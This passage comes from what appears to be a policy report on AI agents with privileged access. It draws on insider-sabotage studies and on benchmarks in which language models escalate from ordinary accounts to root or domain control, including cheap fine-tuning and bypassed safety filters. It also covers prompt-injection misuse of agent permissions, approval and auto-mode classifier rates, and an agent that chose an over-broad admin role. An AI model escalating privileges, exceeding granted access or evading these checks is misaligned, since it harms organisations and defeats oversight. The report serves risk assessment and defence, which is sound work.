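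Whether six or only four of the 26 insiders were technical, it is unlikely to be a coincidence that all four saboteurs were technical staff. If six were technical and one person carried out each act of sabotage, the probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in 1,000. If only four were technical, the probability is far smaller.

One explanation is that fraud and sabotage use different kinds of access. An ordinary bank employee's job already includes moving money or changing records, so they may be able to steal using an account with no special rights. Destroying a whole system usually takes an administrator's powers, which employers mostly give to technical staff. If so, job titles in the data partly reflect access. Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore also suggest that privileged access may matter more than whether a job is technical.

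Motive could also explain why clerks rarely sabotage systems. Revenge played a part in 84% of the incidents that Keeney and colleagues studied, whereas 81% of the insiders in the banking report wanted money. We can't tell from these reports whether clerks are unable to sabotage systems or would rather steal, because the reports include no group of non-technical employees who had administrator rights and wanted revenge.

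A case in the government report shows what someone with no special technical skill can do with extra access. A police communications officer who looked up driving licence records for officers on patrol started selling the information. She then found that her account also let her change the records, which her job did not require. Over two years she created more than 195 licences for people who could not get them legally.

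Access therefore reduced the skill needed for both kinds of harm, though probably more for fraud. Anyone setting a capability threshold for an AI agent that approves payments should look mainly at the banking and government cases. For an agent that administers servers, the sabotage cases are a closer match.

### The size of the losses

Most of the sabotage was cheap. Keeney and colleagues report the following losses, with some of their bands combined here.

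| Financial loss to the organisation | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| $1 to $20,000 | 42% |
| $20,001 to $100,000 | 20% |
| $100,001 to $300,000 | 9% |
| $1 million to $5 million | 9% |
| More than $10 million | 2% |

The median organisation lost $20,000 or less, and about one in nine lost more than $1 million. These figures are in dollars from 1996 to 2002. US prices have roughly doubled since then, but the median loss would still be modest for most companies at today's prices.

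The case at the top of the range is a defence manufacturer that estimated its losses at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people. Its system administrator had built the network and ran it alone. He had moved the production software onto a single server and obtained the only backup tapes. After the company dismissed him, code he had planted deleted the last copy on the server.

This case was so expensive because he controlled both the software and the means of restoring it. An assessor could check whether an AI agent has similar control. If the agent can reach the backups as well as the live system, an action that would otherwise lose a company a day's work might put it out of business.

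Fraud often cost more than sabotage even though it took less technical skill. Losses in the banking report ranged from $168 to more than $691 million and exceeded $500,000 in 30% of cases. In the IT and telecommunications report, about 12 organisations lost more than $400,000, and non-technical staff were responsible for roughly nine of those losses. Technical staff were responsible for about 24 of the 30 or so smaller losses.

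Carnegie Mellon's later study of fraud, *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012), found something similar. In 67 cases of insider fraud in financial services from 2005 onwards, very few of the insiders worked in technical roles. Managers caused an average of $200,105 in damage, compared with $112,188 for other employees. Accountants, whom the study counted as non-managers, averaged $472,096. Losses in these cases seem to depend on how much money a person can direct, which is a matter of authority more than skill.

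Money is also a poor measure of some harms. In one case, a telecommunications employee shut down the system that gave emergency operators the addresses of callers, because he wanted to impress his new supervisor by fixing the crisis. The damage to the company came to a little over $200,000, which would put the case in the middle of the table. But some areas had no backup for their emergency service, so the case belongs with the second size of harm described earlier, disruption to services that many people depend on.

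None of these cases came near the scale of catastrophe that some AI thresholds are meant to prevent. The banking trader's loss was the largest by far, and it came from bad trades rather than destroyed property. The reports are good evidence that access makes it easier to harm one organisation, but they provide almost no evidence about whether one insider could cause a national emergency.

It would also help to know whether insiders do more damage per incident than outsiders. Cummings and colleagues compared their 67 insider cases with 13 frauds by outsiders, and describe the comparison as informal. Thirteen cases are too few for a reliable ratio of insider to outsider losses, especially when the largest case, at $28 million, adds $350,000 to the average across all 80 cases. There is a reasonable argument that inside access raises the chance of success, but there is no good estimate of how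 much it changes the size of the loss.

### How far to trust the percentages

The banking report's 87% is 20 of 23 incidents. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 68% to 95%. For the sabotage report's 30 of 49 incidents, the interval is about 47% to 74%. At least one attack on a credit union appears in both samples, so pooling them as 72 separate incidents would be wrong.

These intervals account only for sampling error, and they treat the cases as a random sample of all insider incidents, which they were not. An incident could enter the collection only if someone noticed it and traced it to an insider, and it then reached the press, a court or the Secret Service. Of 53 reported government cases, the researchers excluded 17 because the culprit turned out not to be an insider or because they could not find enough information.

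Court cases probably overstate the typical loss. Cummings and colleagues explain that organisations often don't pursue insiders in court because the cases are difficult, the sums are small, the sentences are mild or the publicity would hurt. Organisations are more willing to go to court when the offence is serious and they have a good chance of recovering their money.

The effect on the skill figures is less clear. An insider who uses their own account may be easier to identify than one who knows how to hide, which would leave too many simple cases in the record. But an elaborate attack that deletes thousands of files is more likely to make the news. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

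Differences in how likely cases are to be recorded matter more than the confidence interval. In the banking sample, the observed odds of a simple method are 20 to 3. If cases with simple methods are k times as likely as the others to enter the record, the true odds are the observed odds divided by k.

| Chance that a simple case enters the record, compared with other cases | True share of simple cases |
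|---|---|
| One third as likely | 95% |
| Equally likely | 87% |
| Three times as likely | 69% |
| Ten times as likely | 40% |

The ratios are invented, but none is absurd. A factor of three moves the estimate to the edge of the confidence interval, and a factor of ten moves it far outside. Collecting another thousand cases in the same way would narrow the interval but not fix this problem.

The 87% is the share of recorded incidents in which insiders used simple methods. To set a threshold, one would want a different quantity, the chance that an insider limited to simple methods succeeds. This limitation would remain even if the record of harmful incidents were complete.

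Suppose 100 bank employees try to commit fraud with ordinary commands and 20 succeed, while ten others try with programs they have written and three succeed. Ordinary commands would then account for 20 of the 23 successes, or 87%, the same share as in the banking report, even though they worked only 20% of the time and the programs worked 30% of the time. The researchers counted attempts as incidents, but they could study only incidents that came to light, and they don't say how many attempts failed. The reports are therefore not enough to estimate the insider's chance of success in the formula used earlier.

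Human cases can still show that simple methods have been enough many times, in many kinds of organisation. This helps anyone deciding whether a weak model with strong access could do serious harm, because it shows that the danger is real, though not how often an attempt would work.

### Two recent prosecutions

The original cases are more than 20 years old, and companies now have better tools for controlling access, but two recent prosecutions suggest that the basic pattern still holds.

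Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a Washington company that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and stored data for some of them. The company dismissed both men in an online meeting on 18 February 2025, after discovering that Sohaib had a criminal conviction. According to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*, they began to retaliate immediately and deleted about 96 databases of government information over several hours.

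The brothers had experience with this kind of work. The Record reports that in 2014, Muneeb had an IT job at the Department of Homeland Security, Sohaib worked for the State Department through a contractor, and both used their access to take sensitive data. They pleaded guilty to computer and fraud offences in 2015 and went to prison. A decade later, another employer had given them access to government systems.

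Their access mattered more than any unusual skill. The Justice Department's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases* says that Muneeb deleted the databases, many of which held sensitive investigative files and records of freedom of information requests. It also describes an allegation that, about a minute after deleting one database, he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. If so, he already knew how to do the damage and wanted help only with hiding it.

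Both brothers have since been convicted. Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. On 7 May a jury found Sohaib guilty of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. The court had scheduled his sentencing for 9 September. The department's page on the case, last updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026 but does not specify which brother it is for.

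The case also shows that one contractor's access can reach well beyond one organisation. The brothers worked for one company, but the databases belonged to many federal agencies. An assessor who considers only what an AI system could do to the company that runs it would miss the damage it could do to that company's customers.

Davis Lu's sabotage required more technical skill. Lu was a software developer at an Ohio-based company from 2007 to 2019. According to the Justice Department, a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and his access to systems, and he began to plant harmful code on the company's network. Some of it caused crashes and stopped people from logging in. Another piece locked out thousands of users around the world when the company disabled his account in September 2019.

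Lu could write the code himself and had years of experience with the systems it ran on. But he had gaps in his knowledge. Investigators found that he had searched the internet for ways to gain greater privileges and hide activity. The company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A jury convicted him in March 2025, and in August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

All three men were technical workers who acted after losing their jobs or some of their authority, much like the insiders in the sabotage report. But the Akhters used what the report would class as a simple method, a burst of deletions within hours of their dismissal, while Lu used a sophisticated one, preparing software in advance and leaving it to run. A model that could issue database commands but couldn't write reliable code would count as safe under a threshold based on Lu's case, but not under one based on the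 Akhters' case.

The two cases have the same selection problem as the older ones. The men were caught, prosecutors chose to pursue the cases, and the damage was large enough to attract attention. The cases show that such attacks still happen, but not how common they are.

### What breach statistics leave out

Judging by breach counts, insiders appear to be a small and shrinking problem. Verizon's annual study calls the abuse of legitimately held access "privilege misuse". Over three editions, privilege misuse fell from 8% to 7% to 3% of all breaches.

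The share also falls when other kinds of breach become more common, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that fewer insiders misused their access. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 breaches, so 3% is more than 600 cases.

Verizon's definition of a breach matters more for this comparison, because it requires disclosure of data. An insider who deletes a database without copying it has caused an incident but not a breach. On the facts above, Lu's sabotage would not count as a breach. The Akhters' theft of data would, but the deletion of 96 databases alone would not.

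Insiders modified or deleted data in 88% of the incidents that Keeney and colleagues studied, but read, copied or stole it in only 27%. If those proportions are roughly typical, a statistic based on disclosure would probably miss most sabotage cases, which are the most relevant to a destructive AI agent.

Insiders had a larger share in surveys from the period of the older studies. In a 2006 survey of 434 security and law enforcement executives, cited by Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore, respondents attributed 27% of electronic crimes to insiders, 58% to outsiders and 15% to an unknown source. But respondents could count culprits they only suspected, and such guesses can be wrong. The survey and Verizon's data also measure different things, twenty years apart, so the difference between 27% and 3% doesn't show a decline.

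Neither source gives the chance that a particular insider will do harm. Estimating that requires knowing how many people had access and did no harm, which for most organisations is nearly everyone. A low insider share of breaches may reflect honest employees as much as effective controls. Employees' honesty is no evidence about how an AI system will behave, so Verizon's 3% is a weak reason to set a lenient threshold for an agent with the same access.

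### Applying the human cases to AI systems

Human insiders usually gain experience along with their access. In 47 fraud cases with a known timeline, Cummings and colleagues found that employees started the fraud, on average, more than five years after they were hired. That gave them plenty of time to learn which records mattered and which checks were weak.

On its first day, an AI agent can receive the same credentials as an employee of five years. It lacks the knowledge the employee gained in that time, although it may be able to learn some of it quickly from documents and code. Human cases could therefore understate the ability an AI system needs, since the insiders' methods look simple partly because of what they already knew.

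Technical skill is less of an obstacle. A system that could only issue ordinary commands, but had the human insider's position and knowledge, could in principle have carried out some of the recorded sabotage. The exact share is unknown because the 61% of incidents that used only unsophisticated methods include attacks that exploited weaknesses in physical security. The other 39% involved more sophisticated methods such as scripts, toolkits and scans, which are well within the abilities of models that have taken over the simulated networks described earlier.

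For harm to a single organisation, then, weak hacking skills are not a good reason to consider a model safe once it has privileged access. A developer who wants to rely on the model's limitations would need different evidence, for example that it can't tell which of the systems it can reach are critical, or can't carry out a destructive change before someone stops it.

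## Measuring the step from an ordinary account to full control

Most of the human saboteurs received privileged access when they were hired. Many AI agents start with less, often an ordinary account that can run programs and edit its own files but can't change the rest of the machine. Rating such an agent as low-risk because of its account is justified only if the agent can't turn that account into a more powerful one.

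Moving from an ordinary account to full control of a machine is called privilege escalation. On Linux, this means becoming root, the account that controls everything on the machine. An agent that can become root wherever a weakness allows it has administrator access to those machines, regardless of what its owner meant to grant. Sometimes an agent can gain wider access without a weakness in the machine. In the PocketOS incident, covered in a later section, an agent got it through a stored credential.

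In this section, serious harm means loss to one organisation. Becoming root does no damage by itself, and the tests below stop when the model gains control, before any such loss occurs.

### Twelve machines with one weakness each

Most of the evidence on Linux comes from one set of 12 test cases. In *LLMs as Hackers*, Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023) gave AI models a low-privilege account on a virtual machine (a simulated computer, created for the test and deleted afterwards) and told them to become root. Each machine was secure except for one planted weakness, which was a mistake in how the machine was set up or its passwords were managed. The researchers left out flaws in particular versions of software.

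The test machines were newly built because existing training exercises usually contain several weaknesses, so a success doesn't show which kinds the solver can handle. Two professional testers thought the selection was representative of typical training exercises, which is a weaker claim than being representative of the machines companies run.

For comparison, a penetration tester, someone organisations pay to attack their own systems, tried the same cases. The tester had seven years of experience, internet access, a free choice of tools and about five minutes per case. They solved 9 of the 12 cases without hints, and 11 after a one-line hint on each case they had failed. In one of the nine, they recognised a password from an earlier case, so 8 may be a fairer score without hints.

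GPT-4-Turbo, the best of the early models, solved between 4 and 8 cases without hints, depending mainly on how the surrounding software stored its earlier findings. With hints it solved up to 10. Llama 3 8B, a small model that people can run on their own computers, solved none without hints and 2 with them. Two older automated tools solved 1 and 2 cases. In the least expensive GPT-4-Turbo set-up that solved 8 cases, each success cost $1.54 at July 2025 prices, compared with $5.89 for the human tester at a typical salary.

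The early models made basic mistakes. They often displayed the administrator's password and then failed to try it, according to Happe and colleagues. They also repeated nearly identical commands and ignored error messages. On this evidence, an assessor could reasonably have assumed that a small model with an ordinary account would not gain full control of the system.

### Ten runs on every case

Two studies from 2026 reused the same 12 cases. Happe and Cito co-authored both, so neither study is independent of the team that built the benchmark.

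The larger study, *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026), ran each model ten times on each case, for a total of 120 runs per model. A run succeeded if the model became root within 20 rounds, where a round is one response from the model and the commands it contains. A program checked each success by looking for a random secret that only root could read.

The researchers started with Qwen3 4B, a model with four billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The best-known commercial models are generally thought to be far larger. The researchers first trained Qwen3 4B to imitate successful attempts by a larger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. It then practised on computer-generated machines, receiving a reward when it became root and a small bonus for doing so quickly.

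| Model | Success within 20 rounds | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before the added training | 40.8% | $0.0041 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.5% | $0.0285 |
| Qwen3 4B, after the first stage | 79.2% | $0.0027 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.8% | about $0.012 |
| Qwen3 4B, after both stages | 93.3% | $0.0021 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.2% | $0.0047 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | $0.176 |

The trained model was also faster than Claude Opus 4.7. Within five rounds it had succeeded in 78.3% of runs, against 66.7% for Claude.

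However, it succeeded in all ten runs on 11 of the cases and in only two of ten on the other, which belonged to a family of weaknesses that Normann and colleagues had kept out of the added training. The model's chance of failing therefore depends on the weakness it faces, and the 93.3% average doesn't imply a 7% chance of failure on every machine. If half of the weaknesses on a company's machines were as unfamiliar to the model as this one, and it again succeeded on 20% of those and on all the others, its overall success rate would be 60%.

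Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 31B solved the withheld case every time without special training from the researchers. Cheap training may therefore be enough for familiar kinds of weakness, but unfamiliar kinds still seem to need a model with broader knowledge.

### Why best of three gives a higher score

The other study, *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (Probst, Happe and Cito, 2026), tested small models that run on a single consumer graphics card, with some larger ones for comparison. The researchers ran each model three times on each case, for up to 40 rounds, and counted the case as solved if any run succeeded.

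The researchers added software rather than retraining the models. Among other things, the software supplied reference material and made the model analyse each result before acting again. In some tests, the researchers also gave the model a one-line hint about which part of the system to examine.

| Model | Alone | With hints | With added software | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 8% | 17% | 67% |
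| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 25% | 42% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 33% | 25% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |

Neither addition alone helped the two small models much, but together they raised the score from 8% to 67%. Probst and colleagues conclude that these models mainly struggle to find the weakness, and do much better once told where to look. In a real attack, a person or a scanning tool might supply a similar hint. The 17% figure is more relevant for a small model of that generation working alone.

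The two studies measure different things, so the 67% can't be compared directly with the 79.2% that Qwen3 4B reached after its first stage of training. Nor does 67% mean that a single run has a two-in-three chance of success. Suppose a model succeeds in 40% of runs on every case. It would fail three times in a row with probability 0.6³, or about 22%, so it would solve a case at least once in three tries about 78% of the time.

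| Success per run | Best of three, if every case is equally hard |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27% |
| 20% | 49% |
| 40% | 78% |
| 60% | 94% |
| 80% | 99% |

If every case were equally hard and the runs were independent, a model that scored 40% under the first study's method would score 78% under the second's, which takes the best of three runs. A model that always solved the same 40% of cases and never solved the rest would score 40% under both. Qwen3 4B's 40.8% before training could therefore correspond to anything from 41% to 79% on best of three, depending on how its successes were spread across the cases.

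Going the other way requires case-by-case results, which Probst and colleagues give for Llama 3.1 8B. Of the combinations of added software they tested with hints, the best also scored 67%, solving eight cases at least once. It solved three of those eight in only one run out of three, and it succeeded in fewer than half of its 36 runs overall.

An assessor should choose a measure based on how many tries the agent will get. If a failed attempt would trigger an alarm and lead to the agent losing its account, the assessor should use the success rate per run. If the agent works unmonitored every day, even the best-of-three rate may underestimate its chance of success. Longer runs have a similar effect to extra tries. DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded in 52.5% of runs within 20 rounds and 92.5% within 60.

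### How small a model is enough, and what it costs

Llama 3 8B solved none of the cases unaided in the early tests. Qwen3 4B, which is half its size, succeeded in about 41% of runs before any training for the task. Some of that gain may come from the software around the model, since the set-up used by Normann and colleagues let a model issue several commands in one round. Size alone is also a poor guide to success, because they found that Llama 3.2 3B succeeded in only 9.2% of runs and the larger Qwen3 8B in at most 30.8%.

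Running costs now hardly matter. At the rates in the study, a thousand successful escalations would cost about $2 with the trained model and $176 with Claude Opus 4.7. The trained model runs on a graphics card that costs about $2,000. Training it took about 13 hours on four data-centre processors and cost an estimated $121. That estimate covers only the final training runs, not collecting the larger model's attempts, tuning, or the experiments that showed which methods worked, so the first team to do this would pay considerably more. A team that followed the published method could avoid some of those costs.

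This is a problem for a threshold that relies on testing a model as its developer released it. Such a test would have found a success rate of 41% for Qwen3 4B, but a modest amount of further training raised it to 93%. An open-weight model's rating should therefore account for the capability that cheap training could add. Refusals offer little protection either. Llama 3.1 8B was the only model that refused to take part in Probst's tests, and the researchers switched to a public version without its safety filter.

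A threshold that applies only to the most advanced models would probably miss a four-billion-parameter model. That may be reasonable if the threshold is meant to prevent catastrophe, since root access to one machine falls far short of that. It is harder to defend if the aim is to protect a single organisation whose important data is on that machine.

All these rates describe machines that have a usable weakness. On a randomly chosen machine, the chance of escalation is the share of machines with such a weakness multiplied by the model's success rate on them. If one machine in five had a weakness (an invented figure), a model with a 93% success rate would gain control of about 19% of all machines, and a perfect model would gain control of 20%. Fixing half of the weak machines would cut the first model's figure to about 9%. Once a model is this good, the condition of the machines affects the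 risk far more than improving the model further.

### What the test machines leave out

Every machine in the benchmark has a weakness, so the tests can't show what a model does when there is nothing to find. It might stop, or it might keep trying things and break something. Normann and colleagues say they didn't measure whether models stop on well-secured machines. They also told every model to become root, so the results measure ability, not how often an agent would try this during ordinary work.

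No security team was watching the machines, either. This could matter a good deal for small models, which tend to search widely and repeat themselves. Probst and colleagues suggest that defenders monitor for such searching and set up decoys to waste an attacker's time. They didn't test either measure, so we don't know how far these would lower the success rates.

Planted mistakes also differ from flaws in the operating system itself, which are harder to exploit. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) describes a benchmark of 20 real flaws in the core of Linux and 20 in Windows. A model that does well on the 12 cases may do badly on this benchmark, and a machine with no configuration mistakes may still have a flaw in its operating system.

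Another weakness of the 12 cases as evidence is that they are public, so models may have seen them, or even the solutions, during training. Normann's team kept the benchmark's passwords, file names and other details out of the added training and found no matches when they checked. But they couldn't control what the original developers had trained Qwen3 or Claude on. Probst and colleagues point out that the small models scored badly despite possible exposure, so having seen the cases isn't enough to solve them. This argument is less reassuring for Claude's 100% score, because a larger model may remember more of its training data.

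The test also covers only 12 machines. Running each one ten times gives a good estimate of how a model does on them, but one more case from an unfamiliar family could lower the trained model's score by several points.

### Company networks and cloud permissions

On a company network, the equivalent of root is control of the domain. AISI's Zero Energy exercise tests the same step from an ordinary account to full control on a better-defended network. Two other studies used Game of Active Directory, a public practice network with five Windows servers in three domains and many deliberate weaknesses.

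Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, placed two OpenAI models inside this network, one to plan and one to carry out the plan. The models took over user accounts without human help. Happe and Cito also searched the logs for signs that the models had memorised the network, such as using a password before finding it, and saw none.

A later study reports much more extensive control. Dos Santos (2026), in *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, gave nine newer models one low-privilege account and ran each model three times. Claude Opus 4.8 took control of all three domains in a median of 134 minutes.

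That result depended on a tool the author built himself. With it, the nine models covered 96% to 100% of the attack techniques in the test. Three Claude Opus models covered 21% to 54% without it. An attacker may need only one route that works, so coverage doesn't measure the chance of taking control. The tool includes instructions for 22 specialised agents and plans for seven multi-stage attacks, so it supplied much of the expertise.

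There seems to be no benchmark yet for how often an agent turns limited permissions in a cloud account into wider ones. The nearest measurement is of how often agents misuse permissions they already have. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models on 100 harmless requests, adding an attacker's instructions to each request in five ways. On average, the attacks succeeded in 90.55% of cases when the agents worked step by step and 79.05% when they made a plan first. More capable models tended to be easier to manipulate, apparently because they are better at following complex instructions. An attacker who can direct an agent in this way can use whatever permissions its owner has granted, without having to escalate them.

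## Recording the access AI agents are actually given

The damage a manipulated or mistaken agent can do depends first on its permissions. A product description is rarely enough to determine them, because the same agent may have very different permissions at two companies and may get its access from several places. In this section, serious harm means loss to one organisation, except in the part on AI developers, whose internal agents help build models that many people will use.

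### Where an agent's access comes from

An organisation can give an agent its own account, as it would a new employee. The account's permissions then limit the damage the agent can do directly, and the logs record its actions under its own name. Cyber agencies from five countries recommend this in the joint guidance mentioned earlier, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They want each agent to have a unique identity with its own cryptographic keys. They also want organisations to keep a register of agents and refuse access to any agent or key not on it.

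A separate account still doesn't show who told the agent to act. The agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and so has broad write access on company devices. Someone outside the IT department asks it to install a patch and clear the firewall logs. It does both because its own permissions allow both. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its greater rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. Unless the agent's log also records who gave the instruction, investigators will learn only that the agent cleared the firewall logs.

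Many coding agents work through their user's account instead, so they can read, change and delete whatever the user can. An engineer may delete a live system only twice a year, but her agent has permission to do so all day. This problem came up in the outage involving Amazon's coding agent Kiro, covered in the next section. Sharing an account also makes actions harder to trace, because the logs show the engineer's name for both her actions and the agent's.

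*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a NIST project on this problem. The project would explore how access systems can tell agents from people and how to link an agent's actions to the person who authorised them. The paper is a draft and consists mostly of questions. NIST has since released a summary of the comments and is still inviting more, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which uses "SI" (super intelligence) where the paper used "AI".

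An agent can also use a stored credential, such as a password or key that someone saved in a settings file. Any agent that can read the file can use the key, even if it was meant for something else, as in the PocketOS incident. The possible damage depends on what the key opens, which may have nothing to do with the agent's task. If several programs share the key, nobody can tell from the log which one used it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that attackers can steal keys that organisations share between agents, protect poorly or never change.

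One agent may have all three kinds of access. For example, a coding agent could have its own account on the company's code repository, run under a developer's login on her laptop, and find a database key in one of her folders. A list of the accounts the company created for the agent would leave out most of what the agent can reach.

### Why agents get more access than they need

Under least privilege, the agent in that example would have its own account and nothing else. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two everyday examples of organisations breaking this rule: a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

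The rule is inconvenient to follow because an agent with too few permissions stops at once, and someone has to work out what is missing and grant it. Excess permissions cause no visible problem until something goes wrong. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker later compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they record these as the actions of a trusted agent.

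Even a careful organisation may not know which permissions an agent needs, because the agent works out its steps as it goes. A payroll clerk's duties, by contrast, are fairly stable, so an employer can list the systems the clerk needs. Booth and colleagues leave open how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user has a right to see the combined answer.

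Agents can also select excessive permissions themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing data but chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated check blocked the change.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. But organisations increasingly use agents in mission-critical systems, so an assessor can't assume that an organisation follows this advice.

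### How often coding agents act without approval

The best data on everyday practice come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked users to approve each action. The paper reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

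Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but watching is poor protection against a deletion that takes a second. Many of the interruptions had little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

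By the summer, many users had switched off at least some of the prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62% of users had either used this mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. About half of active command-line users (49.5%) had written a rule that approves some commands in advance. The rule covered every shell command for 5%, and was broad enough to be nearly equivalent for another 43%. Anthropic's wording is unclear about whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule, so either about half or about a quarter of active users had given the agent almost unlimited approval.

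Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. However, the same users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, so they evidently read some requests more closely than others.

Anthropic also tested this directly. It paid a research vendor to run a coding study with 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews each action and blocks the ones it judges too risky. The published totals imply these results:

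| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have caught only 89.6%. At their overall rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, but they caught six. The two kinds of reviewer seem to have trouble with some of the same commands, so an assessor shouldn't treat them as independent safeguards.

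In the earlier example, an invented reviewer cut an insider's chance of success from 50% to 5%. At the rates reported here, a reviewer as inattentive as the testers would cut it only to about 43%, and auto mode would cut it to 5.5%. Human attention also fades during a session. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a separate study by Anthropic, so many of them probably see far more than 50 prompts.

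Several things weaken the comparison. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when it runs with fewer interruptions. The testers worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than people working on their own code. The commands were clearly dangerous, and subtler ones might get past either reviewer more often. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still misses 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about attackers who plant instructions in material an agent reads than about accidents.

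Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But people may choose the two modes for different kinds of work, and the safety systems may flag sessions differently in each mode. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

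Coding is only part of what agents do. For the February study, Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents that its customers had built on its models. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible. At that rate, an agent that made 500 tool calls a day would take four irreversible actions a day, though most of these might be as minor as sending an email to a customer.

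Claude made these classifications from limited context, and Anthropic can't see any checks that customers make later. Claude also judged each action in isolation, so it could have missed harm that builds up over several reversible steps. Human involvement fell from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Step-by-step approval is hardest to keep up on long tasks, which also need the most capable agents.

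### What companies publish about the agents they sell

The fullest source on agents from other companies is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. The researchers used public documents and didn't test the agents. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments.

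| Published control or information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way for the user to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Isolation from the rest of the computer or network | 9 |
| Detailed records of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Stable identifying details that websites can check | 7 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |

A company may have a control and not describe it, so a missing entry doesn't show that the control is missing. Still, four agents that run autonomously had no documented way to stop them. Six agents presented themselves to websites as ordinary browsers, which makes it harder for the owner of a damaged site to show that an agent was responsible. By contrast, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests cryptographically, so a site can verify where they came from.

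Approval rules varied by product type. Some coding agents asked for approval before editing files or running commands, while some browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as payments. The rules can also vary within one product. The business software company HubSpot lets customers build agents that ask for approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically when data changes can run without approval. An assessor therefore needs the settings of the specific installation as well as the product's name.

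Staufer and colleagues included only publicly available products, so the index leaves out agents that companies use solely in-house, including some of those with the most sensitive access.

### Agents inside AI developers

If an AI developer's own agents write training code or produce training data, a mistake or sabotage could carry over into models that other people use later. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of work a privileged task, defined as one that materially shapes a developer's research, development or operational infrastructure. Privileged tasks cover AI research and development, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, alignment and safety research, and maintaining core infrastructure.

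A privileged task doesn't necessarily require privileged access. An agent that writes training examples may have no administrator rights, yet it can influence how the next model behaves. Charnock and colleagues' definition includes any model that does such work inside a developer, even if the public can also use it. Most earlier definitions, like the one this report uses for internal deployment, cover only systems that stay within the organisation. The broader definition is more useful for judging a model's position, because releasing a model to customers does not reduce its access to the training code.

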